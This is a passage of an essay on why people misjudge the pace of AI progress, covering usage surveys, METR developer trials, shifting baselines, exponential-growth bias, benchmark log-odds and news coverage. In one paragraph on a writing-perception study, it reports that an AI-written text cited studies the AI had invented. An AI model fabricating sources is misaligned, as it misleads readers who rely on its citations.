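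Curiosity about a new release may account for some of the rise after the launch. But people's work can't have changed much in three days, so the default setting probably made a big difference.

OpenAI's January 2026 report compared usage among Plus subscribers, who all have the same access to reasoning models. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user, measured by how much text the model generated while working through problems. Heavy users sent more messages and also used almost three times as much reasoning per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. A few extremely heavy users at OpenAI could inflate that figure, because it compares an average with a median. It could also be too low, because it excludes Codex, the coding tool that OpenAI's engineers mostly use.

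Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis. Most had therefore tried both, so lack of exposure can't be the main reason some business customers remain unimpressed.

OpenAI calls the difference between what its tools can do and how people typically use them a "capability overhang". Simo, an OpenAI executive, made the same case in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, and described closing the gap as the company's task for the year. But people who use little of a model's reasoning aren't necessarily missing out. Someone who wants a birthday message in better English needs very little reasoning, and more of it would only make her wait. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI treats heavy use of reasoning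 as if it were productivity, and that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use. The objection is fair, even though OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time, because those people may have had jobs that suited AI better.

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the analyst Evans offered a less flattering explanation of the gap. He pointed out that 80% of users turn to ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, and suggested that talk of a capability gap was a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacked a product most people needed. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Evans wrote that at least 90% of users don't pay. He saw OpenAI's move into advertising partly as a way to pay for giving them its strongest models. If Evans is right about demand, better access alone would not change many opinions.

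Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in summer 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. Among workers, 55% didn't use AI for their job even once a month. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. Most workers therefore probably have little or no recent experience of AI at work, and those who can describe large time savings are a small and unusual group.

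Even the heaviest users outside the AI companies see progress late. Axios noted that staff at the big developers work with unreleased models for weeks before the public gets them.

### Simple mistakes

An AI model can do something difficult and then fail at something a child could manage. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, recounts how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out how to play tic-tac-toe with a user by sending commands to an online whiteboard's software, and then lost the game. Anyone who watched a person lose like that would doubt their other abilities, usually with good reason. The inference is much weaker for AI because its abilities are so uneven. But a mistake like this is easy to understand and share, while few people can tell whether controlling the whiteboard was hard.

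Models have also improved at simple things. SimpleBench tests common sense with questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan after three minutes. By March 2026, the best models had roughly reached human level, with about twice the best score from a year and a half earlier.

Other failures persist, and one way of measuring them can make progress look like decline. On some tests, a model can decline to answer, and its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. Kirgis reports that more capable models tend to have higher rates on one such test. For example, an older model might get 40 of 100 questions right, get 30 wrong and decline 30, for a rate of 30 out of 60, or 50%. If a newer model gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The newer model answers 20 more questions correctly, but users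 still get 30 wrong answers.

Consistency has improved slowly too. Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton gave models the same tasks repeatedly and found that accuracy had risen much more than consistency. How much this matters depends on the work. A model that succeeds at each stage of a three-stage job half the time completes the whole job only 12.5% of the time. At 80% per stage, it completes the job about half the time. This is why Kirgis considers 50% success on a six-hour task essentially useless.

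That verdict is too harsh for work that is quick to check. A programmer who can test the result in a minute could let the model try three times, and three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though. In METR's results, GPT-5 failed many tasks near its horizon every time, and retrying those wouldn't help.

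A user who notices a silly mistake may be wrong about what AI can do but still have good reason to be cautious about relying on it. If she can't predict where the next mistake will be, she has to check everything, which uses up some of the time the better model saves.

### Judging an upgrade without its name

When a new model appears, people may react to things other than its capability, such as its tone. Some ChatGPT users complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o because they had grown used to the older model's tone and felt that GPT-5 had less personality. Altman agreed the next day to let Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5*, 2025).

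Fast Company linked GPT-5's muted reception to how few people had used reasoning models. But GPT-5 gave people who had used only GPT-4o automatic access to reasoning for the first time, so it should have seemed a bigger leap to them than to people who already used o3. Fast Company's explanation works only if most of those GPT-4o users had no task that needed reasoning, so it depends on task ceilings.

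A blind comparison can remove the effect of a model's name and publicity. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, people enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The results depend on what people ask. If a newer model is clearly better on 10% of requests and voters split evenly on the rest, it wins only 55% of the votes. If it is clearly better on half of them, it wins 75%. A narrow win can therefore hide a large improvement on hard tasks. A vote on a single answer also can't show how well a model handles a day-long job, and voters may reward a pleasant tone, as GPT-4o's admirers did.

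People can sometimes tell which text AI wrote even without labels. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the reasoning in two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by AI. At least 90% correctly guessed which was which. The AI text scored lower on average, by 0.32 points among people who had first received some instruction in logic and by 0.64 among those who had not.

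Cun and colleagues concluded that people's existing views of AI influenced their ratings. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the AI text was worse, or that reading it shaped the views people then expressed. Some errors also favoured AI, as when people who preferred its text praised the studies it cited, which the AI had invented. Although the experiment compared AI with a human, blind tests of model versions should also ask participants to guess which is which, because regular users might recognise a favourite by its style.

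### Does using AI change what people expect?

People who use AI more expect more from it. In Anthropic's August 2026 survey of US adults, 56% of those who regularly used AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of the eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of people who had never used it, according to TecnoAndroid.

Using AI may have convinced people that it will improve, or people who already expected it to improve may have been the first to try it. A person's job could also affect both their use of AI and their expectations. An accountant has more opportunities to use AI than a roofer, and more reason to think about what it will do next. One survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

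A second survey, the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, offers a partial check. It launched in April 2026 and links people's answers to records of how they use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The New Indian Express reported in *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* that, among about 9,700 respondents, those who delegated more work to Claude expected AI to take on a larger share of their work within a year. But Anthropic, quoted by The Decoder, called expectations about the pace of progress "strikingly consistent" across groups.

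The two findings are consistent if people who delegate more to AI think it can already do more, but expect it to improve about as fast as everyone else expects. Use would then mostly affect what people believe AI can do now. This conclusion is tentative because every respondent already used Claude, and the survey can't show how a person's views change after trying AI for the first time.

Professional experience may also affect these judgements. People with at least 15 years in their line of work thought AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. Experienced workers may be better at spotting AI's mistakes, or they may have harder jobs.

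An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could take people who have never used AI and give one group a frontier model for several months, another an older model, and a third neither. If using AI changes people's beliefs about it, the groups' forecasts should diverge. The frontier group's forecasts should change most if people can notice the difference between the models.

### When experience overstates the benefit

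Users can also overestimate AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most short enough to finish in an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task and compared the times.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Yet Bowley (2026) recalls in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had made them faster. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. People who know such a project well already work quickly in it, so AI probably had less room to speed them up than it would have had with a newcomer.

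The trial is weak evidence about programmers in general because it had 16 developers and its interval almost reaches zero. The developers' mistaken self-assessment matters more here. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the claim that AI slows developers down. That lesson is also a reason to be careful with Lazer and colleagues' figures on hours saved, which rely entirely on workers' own estimates.

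METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) why its results were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour, so the most enthusiastic users tended to stay away. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

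A trial can badly underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 22%, but if she keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers will find only 5%.

METR's (2026) raw estimates suggest a speed-up. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. Bowley warns that some people have shared the first estimate as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

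A developer who turns down paid work rather than do it without AI values the tool. But the first trial shows that people can value AI and still misjudge how much time it saves, perhaps because the work feels easier. Some participants in the second trial also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

### Usefulness as the yardstick

People who shrug at a new model may not be mistaken. Most have no reason to care whether AI can do a hard mathematics problem. It makes sense for them to judge it by what it does for them, and benchmark scores can't show that they are wrong about that. Evans argues that if people use AI a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, it hasn't changed their lives.

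Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that new capabilities change the economy slowly because people first have to turn them into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. On this view, waiting for practical results before being impressed makes more sense than relying on test scores.

Software development provides some of the clearest evidence. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Part of the reason may be that writing code is only one stage of making software. If coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, the total work falls by about 23%. The team can then publish only about 30% more releases. Customers could therefore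 see little change even though AI had transformed the developers' coding.

Developers may also have become less impressed. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI is very unlikely to have become so much less helpful while models were improving. Developers may have started counting the time they spend correcting its output, or forgotten how long the work used to take. Atlassian may also have surveyed a different mix of people. Given how badly METR's participants judged their own speed, neither figure is a good measure of the hours saved.

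Companies often found AI most valuable after reorganising roles and workplaces around it, according to Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. A company that only gives its staff a chatbot might reasonably conclude that AI has made little difference, while a competitor with the same model gets much more from it. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so the interviews provide little evidence about companies that tried AI and gave up.

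The usefulness argument defends the ordinary user well, but personal usefulness is a poor guide to how quickly AI is improving or what others can do with it. Someone who has no use for a new model could still lose her savings to a criminal who uses it. AI is also becoming more useful in places few people see, including the companies that build it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when METR includes models from other companies, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. But if even the lower figure is right, AI is already very useful for making better AI, and people who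 use it to write emails would have no way of noticing this.

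## Why people misjudge slow and accelerating change

Even people who use the newest model for hard tasks and read the benchmark tables can misjudge how fast AI is improving. People tend to judge new things against recent experience, to notice a change more readily when it crosses a visible threshold, and to underestimate growth that compounds. Psychologists have good evidence for all three habits, but most of it comes from studies of weather, epidemics and invented statistics, and it applies only partly to AI.

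### Shifting baselines

In a shifting baseline, recent experience gradually replaces an old standard of comparison. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly this happens with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets that mentioned weather in each county each week, and compared the counts with the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years.

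People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. In cold weeks, a temperature 3°C below the county's 1981–1990 average drew extra comment at first, but not after more than five consecutive years of similar cold. The effect faded even faster in hot, humid weeks, although those estimates are less precise. People seem to have judged the weather against that of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

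To check whether people had stopped commenting because the temperatures no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of all the tweets that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so they were still making people unhappy.

A moving baseline hides how much conditions have changed in total, but not how fast they are changing. Suppose temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the weather five years earlier. Every year will feel 0.25°C warmer than usual, in the fifth decade as much as in the first. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions century, an average of 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected.

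The same arithmetic applies to AI. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Someone who compares each new model with the best one from a year earlier sees about the same gap every time, however far AI has come since GPT-4, and may well find new models boring. But she could still notice the yearly gap growing from 6 points to 14, as it did when reasoning models arrived. Shifting baselines therefore explain indifference to new models better than they explain low forecasts.

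The speed at which people adjust to changing weather doesn't carry over to AI. If people judged AI against what they knew two to eight years earlier, they would compare the models of late 2026 with those of 2018 to 2024 and be astonished. Anyone who finds today's models ordinary must have adjusted within months. Such fast adjustment is plausible because people can use a chatbot every day but live through the first week of March only once a year, though tweets about the cold can't confirm it.

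Tweets also measure what people think is worth saying, not necessarily what they believe. In a simple first analysis, Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change across counties was correlated with temperatures relative to the shifting baseline, even after they allowed for longer-term warming, but they called for more work on the link. They thought storms, floods and wildfires might be harder to get used to than a change in average temperature.

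### The AI effect

Computer scientists use the term "AI effect" for people's tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. Many people regarded strong chess as a mark of high intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Afterwards, people commonly described computer chess as mere calculation.

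A person can remember every advance in AI, and how bad earlier machines were, and still think AI is no closer to being intelligent. This happens when they stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it. They are then defining intelligence as whatever machines can't yet do, so no advance can count as progress toward it.

People are often right to drop a test of intelligence after a machine passes it. They chose chess because people who play it well usually have other abilities too. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing except play chess. Its victory showed that a machine can play chess well without general intelligence. Benchmarks deserve similar suspicion when developers can train for them.

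One way to tell good revisions from bad ones is to check whether the critic named a better test before AI passed it. In mathematics, for example, Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having original insights. That was a sensible reason not to be too impressed by a FrontierMath score. He also forecast a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027. He now calls that estimate "woefully off", and reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and apparently a Millennium Prize Problem.

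Others had also treated open problems as a demanding test. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Critics can still question whether the proofs are correct or how much people helped, but anyone who now says open problems never required much insight should explain why so few people said so in 2025.

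The AI effect probably matters less in surveys that name a task, because people can say whether AI can design and run a scientific study without deciding whether that takes intelligence. The effect therefore doesn't explain well why the public and Anthropic's staff differ over when AI will manage particular tasks. It can affect answers more when pollsters ask about "artificial general intelligence" or how impressive AI is.

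### Crossing a visible line

Slow change is easier to see when it is shown as a yes-or-no outcome. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 Americans one graph each, covering about 80 winters in a fictional town. Some people saw the average temperature for each winter, while others saw only whether the local lake had frozen. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the temperature and lake graphs had equally strong trends, and they made the underlying conditions change at a constant rate.

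Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much climate change had affected the town. The average rating was 7.5 among those who saw the lake records and 6.6 among those who saw temperatures. These averages exclude 33 people who had failed an attention check or barely looked at the graph. In the published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the difference is 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings were normally distributed, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

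People who saw the lake records even thought the temperature had risen more, although they had seen no temperatures. The result held in a replication with 440 people and in a test with 301 people in which the temperature graphs included a trend line. It also held when Liu and colleagues used records from five real lakes, with average ratings of 7.76 and 6.71.

A second experiment, with 398 recruits, investigated why. In the lake group, 73% said the data contained a point that departed sharply from the usual pattern, compared with 56% of the temperature group. In both groups, people who saw such a point rated the impact of climate change higher.

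A statistical model also detected a sudden shift in the frozen-or-not record, although there was none. For each year, it calculated the probability that the earlier and later data came from different distributions. With temperature data, it could attribute a slow drift to ordinary variation between winters. A frozen-or-not record has no separate measure of variation that could account for the drift, so a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like an abrupt change in the odds of freezing.

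Losing a frozen lake may also upset people more than a change in average temperature. Liu and colleagues tested this with another 200 people by relabelling the same yes-or-no graphs "above 29°F" and "below 29°F". The frozen-lake labels raised the ratings when the trend was faint but made little difference when it was clear.

AI can give the same impression of sudden change. Suppose a programmer will hand over a one-hour task only if a model succeeds at least 80% of the time. By the simplified curve from the previous section, the model needs a 50% time horizon of four hours. As the horizon doubles from 15 minutes to 30 minutes, then to one, two and four hours, the chance of success rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. The first four models look useless to her, but the fifth changes how she works, and she may tell her friends that AI has suddenly become good at programming.

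Yes-or-no milestones can therefore make people notice progress, but they don't make their view of it more accurate. The lake graphs made warming seem larger and led people to see a break that didn't exist, and the 1-to-10 scale had no correct answer. Someone who follows only milestones will also see nothing happening between them. Another limitation, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge for the climate and which also applies to AI, is that participants saw 80 years at a glance, whereas in real life people experience change bit by bit.

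### Growth that compounds

People may show exponential-growth bias partly because compounding growth can look unimpressive at first. Yates (2021), in *The dangers of allowing exponential growth*, notes that people often use "exponential" to mean rapid or large, though exponential growth needn't be either.

In a classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave people a pollution index for five successive years, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to forecast its value five years later. Each value is roughly 2.7 times the one before. If that growth continues, the index will reach about 22,000.

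Most people guess far too low. Looking back on these results, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, explained that people's forecasts fitted a simple model. People did multiply by a constant factor each year, but they used one that was much too small. If the true growth factor is e^b, the model's factor is:

αe^(βb)

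Here α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1, so a β of 0.2 means people multiply the index by about 1.22 each year instead of 2.72. Their forecast for five years ahead is then about 400, less than 2% of the right answer. Longer series did not improve people's forecasts, as the title says. If the same is true of AI, seeing more model releases won't by itself teach people how fast AI is growing.

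*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reversed the pollution series, so that it fell from 22,026 to 403 over the five years and the best forecast was 3. People judged falling series more accurately. A falling price for the same piece of AI work might therefore help them judge the trend better than a rising time horizon would.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. One problem is clear from the task itself, since the answer of 22,000 is right only if pollution keeps multiplying at the same rate. A participant who expected the government to step in, or the factories to run out of fuel, could sensibly have given a much lower number.

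#### Guessing what has already happened

Asking about the past removes this difficulty. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) report three online studies they ran with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first study, participants guessed the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. These numbers were already on record, so participants could not justify a low answer by predicting that growth would stop.

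On average, participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so the curve they estimated was too flat. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which suggests that the errors came partly from people's politics, or the politicians they listened to, as well as from poor arithmetic.

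Something similar could happen with AI. Someone who knows quite accurately what current models can do, but remembers GPT-4 as better than it was, would underestimate how fast AI has improved.

#### Whether correction helps

In their second study, Lammers and colleagues told half the participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Compared with the control group, these participants made guesses closer to the real curve, though still not accurate, and supported social distancing more strongly.

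In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then predicted the total 15 days later. Half, the control group, made only that prediction. The others first estimated the total at four intermediate points, three days apart, which made it easier to see that the number would double five times and end up 32 times as high. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's, and they were again more supportive of social distancing.

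The two effects on support had p-values of 0.019 and 0.024, not far below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The studies also measured support only minutes after the correction, when the virus dominated the news. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suspect theirs worked partly because the threat was so personal. An explanation of AI time horizons might not hold people's attention as well.

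Plotting growth on a logarithmic axis can also help. Each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so constant doubling makes a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth, and a logarithmic axis reduced the error. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* analysed 2,360 forecasts from 120 people during the pandemic. Forecasts from logarithmic graphs came close to the target, while those from ordinary graphs badly underestimated growth, especially late in the epidemic.

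People are also unlikely to seek such help. In the experiment described in *Misperception of Exponential Growth: Are People Aware of Their Errors?*, participants greatly overestimated their accuracy even though they were paid according to their performance. A calculator would fix their arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how the growth works.

### A worked example with time horizons

If a time horizon doubles every d months, its length after t months is:

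H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon at the start. In January 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The horizon doubled 2.4 times in nine months, so the doubling time, d, is about 3.7 months. A straight line through the same two points rises by 29 minutes a month.

| Date | Straight line | Constant doubling | METR's figure |
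|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| March 2026 | about 7 hours | about 11 hours | at least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | about 11 hours | about 50 hours | about a working week |

The March figure is for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested that month. The November 2026 figure for GPT-6 Astra, which is third-hand, comes from METR's new set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

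Four months after the second measurement, the straight-line forecast is only four hours below the constant-doubling forecast. After a year, it is less than a quarter of the constant-doubling forecast. Exponential-growth bias therefore distorts forecasts for the next decade far more than forecasts for next month.

The table illustrates the trend but doesn't establish it. A straight line and an exponential curve fit any two rising points equally well, and a different pair of models would give a different doubling time. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. If the 320-minute value were 20% lower and the 60-minute value stayed the same, constant doubling would give about 8 hours for March 2026 and 30 hours for November. The straight line would still be much further from METR's figures than constant doubling.

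### Does this bias explain the public's forecasts?

LEAP's public respondents nearly matched the experts in forecasting an 80% time horizon of about three hours for the end of 2026, but did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2037. Exponential-growth bias would produce roughly this pattern, since it lowers long-range forecasts much more than near-term ones.

Straight-line thinking doesn't fully explain why the public's median date is so late, though. If the 80% horizon had been zero when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and had risen in a straight line to three hours at the end of 2026, the same line would reach eight hours in early 2033, about four years before the public's median date.

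The model of Wagenaar and Sagaria's results allows for larger errors than a straight line does. The public's answers implied a doubling about every seven years, while METR had measured one about every seven months for the 50% horizon. The ratio gives a β of about 0.08, well within the usual range of below 0.2. The experts' answers implied a doubling about every three years, which gives a β of 0.19, also within the range. However, many of the experts work with exponential trends for a living, and may have expected progress to slow because computing power or training data would run short. A low forecast alone doesn't show whether the forecaster made an arithmetic error or had a considered view about limits.

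Todd gives an example of the second kind. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower trend, so many of his forecasts ended up about halfway between the two. They were too low, but hedging between two plausible trends doesn't mean he failed to understand compounding.

The climate and epidemic experiments didn't ask about AI, so they can't settle which explanation is right. A direct test could borrow the design of the third coronavirus study. Researchers would tell people that the time horizon is three hours, ask them to suppose that it keeps doubling every seven months, and ask how long it will be in five years. The correct answer is about 28 working weeks. People who give a much lower answer have trouble with compounding. If they answer correctly but give a far lower figure when asked what they expect to happen, they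 don't believe that the trend will last.

Exponential-growth bias probably contributes to the public's low forecasts, but no one has compared the two answers to test this, and the size of its effect is unknown. Many respondents may also not have known how fast the horizon had been growing, in which case they couldn't have underestimated its growth rate in the way that Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants did.

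### Small scores at the start of a benchmark

Benchmark scores are also hard to judge because they run from 0% to 100% and can't keep doubling. Todd says he used to underrate small early gains. He now argues that, when progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%, and a much bigger one than a rise from 10% to 12%. This is nearly right if gains are measured in log-odds, where the first two are almost equal and the third is much smaller.

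The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At a 2% chance of success, the odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, and the log-odds are −3.89. At 4%, the odds are 0.0417 and the log-odds are −3.18.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Odds multiply by | Log-odds rise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.04 | 0.71 |
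| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.25 | 0.81 |

Log-odds are the natural scale here because Epoch AI's index is based on an S-curve. In its formula, the log-odds of a model's expected score equal the benchmark's slope times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On a given benchmark, equal gains in capability therefore add equal amounts to the log-odds.

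If each new model adds 0.71 to capability, the scores run 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 26%, 42%, 60%, 75% and 86%. Someone who watches the percentages sees a slow start, then a sudden rush, then a slowdown, even though capability rises steadily. A forecaster who looks only at the first step, from 2% to 4%, might expect two more points with each new model and so predict 12% four models later, when the score would be 42%.

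The early steps are also the hardest to trust. On a 50-question test, a rise from 2% to 4% means the model got two questions right instead of one, which could easily be luck. It is reasonable to ignore a single result like that, but it is a mistake to keep measuring progress in percentage points after results from several models have confirmed the trend. The S-curve is also only an approximation.

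### Curves that flatten

People can also make the opposite error and expect exponential growth to continue when it later slows. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most exponential growth has a limit, so a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, may be a better long-run guide.

Exponential and logistic curves are very hard to tell apart early on. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 8 after three years. If it instead follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, it reaches 7.5, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. After seven years, the exponential curve reaches 128 and the logistic curve reaches 56. *Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, a blog post about early coronavirus forecasts, makes the same point about the internet bubble of 1999, when the early growth in "eyeballs" also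 fitted an exponential curve.

A participant in the third coronavirus study who followed the rule perfectly would have predicted a 32-fold rise in cases in 15 days. US cases didn't keep doubling every three days for long, and growth slowed in April 2020 as people stayed at home. The prediction would have been too high, partly because people acted on warnings like it. The calculation was still worth doing, because it showed what would happen if nothing changed.

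Scores on any benchmark must flatten as they approach 100%. A time horizon has no ceiling, but its growth could still slow if developers ran short of money, electricity or useful training data. The measured trend may also not carry over to real work, as Naam argued from OpenAI's internal figures.

So far, people who expected rapid growth in AI have been only a little too optimistic. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI accelerates its own development. The scenario even underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company earns at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's real rate was about $65 billion. When company leaders promise something in six months, Todd suggests expecting it to take between six and 18.

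That is a good record over 18 months, but it is weak evidence about 2030. An exponential curve and a logistic one give almost the same forecasts until growth begins to slow, so people who extended the trend would have been just as accurate so far if AI progress were about to slow.

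## How news organisations select and frame AI progress

People who don't follow AI benchmarks can still learn about AI progress from the news. AI gets plenty of coverage, but a gradual trend is harder to turn into a story than a product launch or a stock-market crash. Someone could therefore read about AI every day and still have a poor idea of how fast it is improving.

### Why a launch is easier to report than a trend

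News values are the criteria by which journalists judge whether an event is worth reporting. The classic list comes from *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965). One factor on the list is "frequency", meaning how long an event takes to unfold and acquire meaning. A murder fits between two issues of a daily paper, but a slower development goes unreported unless it reaches a dramatic climax. The paper gives the example of a dam, whose construction gets no attention until the day it opens.

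Events are also more likely to become news if they are large or easy to interpret. A two-point rise on Epoch AI's index is small, and a reader could take it for steady progress, diminishing returns or noise.

The dam comparison fits AI imperfectly, because a dam opens once, at its full size, while AI models launch every few weeks and each launch shows only the latest step. GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, which is equivalent to roughly a dozen launches at an average of two points per new record. A reporter who covered them all and compared each model with the one before would have written a dozen stories about minor improvements.

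Galtung and Ruge expected weeklies, quarterlies and yearbooks to cover some of the trends that daily papers miss. They also used frequency, the time an event takes to unfold, to explain why bad news is reported so readily, since a house takes far longer to build than to burn down. Similarly, a chatbot can make an embarrassing mistake in seconds, but making such mistakes rarer takes months.

They derived all this from what they called common-sense psychology, without data on journalists at work. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, checked a later list of ten news values against 711 lead stories from ten UK newspapers in November 2014. Both researchers read every story and settled disagreements by discussion. They found bad news in 62% of the stories, surprise in 49% and good news in 19%.

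The average story met about three of the ten criteria, which is easy when the criteria are this broad. The sample also contained no stories that editors had rejected. The study therefore describes published news well, but it can't show that being surprising gets an event into the paper, because nobody knows how many surprising events the papers ignored.

News organisations sometimes report trends without a news event. One of the most-tweeted UK news items of 2014 was a Telegraph infographic of the number of Palestinian children killed by Israeli forces over time. Harcup and O'Neill took it as support for earlier research suggesting that a good graphic can make data popular when there is no new development to report. METR's time-horizon chart has the same advantage, since it shows years of small steps in one picture.

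### From test result to headline

Suppose a company launches a model that raises the record on the index by two points. On launch day, a reporter will rely mostly on the company's own scores, because outside testers need time. Newsrooms short of time and money are more likely to use well-prepared press releases, according to research that Harcup and O'Neill review. AI developers can afford to produce such releases.

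An editor then decides whether the launch deserves a story, and a familiar name makes one more likely. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 AI articles that 15 English-language outlets published between 2022 and 2024. Only 9.2% were mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Of those, 82.5% mentioned ChatGPT, 15.7% mentioned Google's Gemini or its predecessor Bard, and 2.5% mentioned Claude.

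Yet a Claude model ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index in early 2024. The imbalance in coverage is understandable, since far more people used ChatGPT and part of the period predates Claude. But a reader who followed AI through ChatGPT stories could easily have missed the change of leader.

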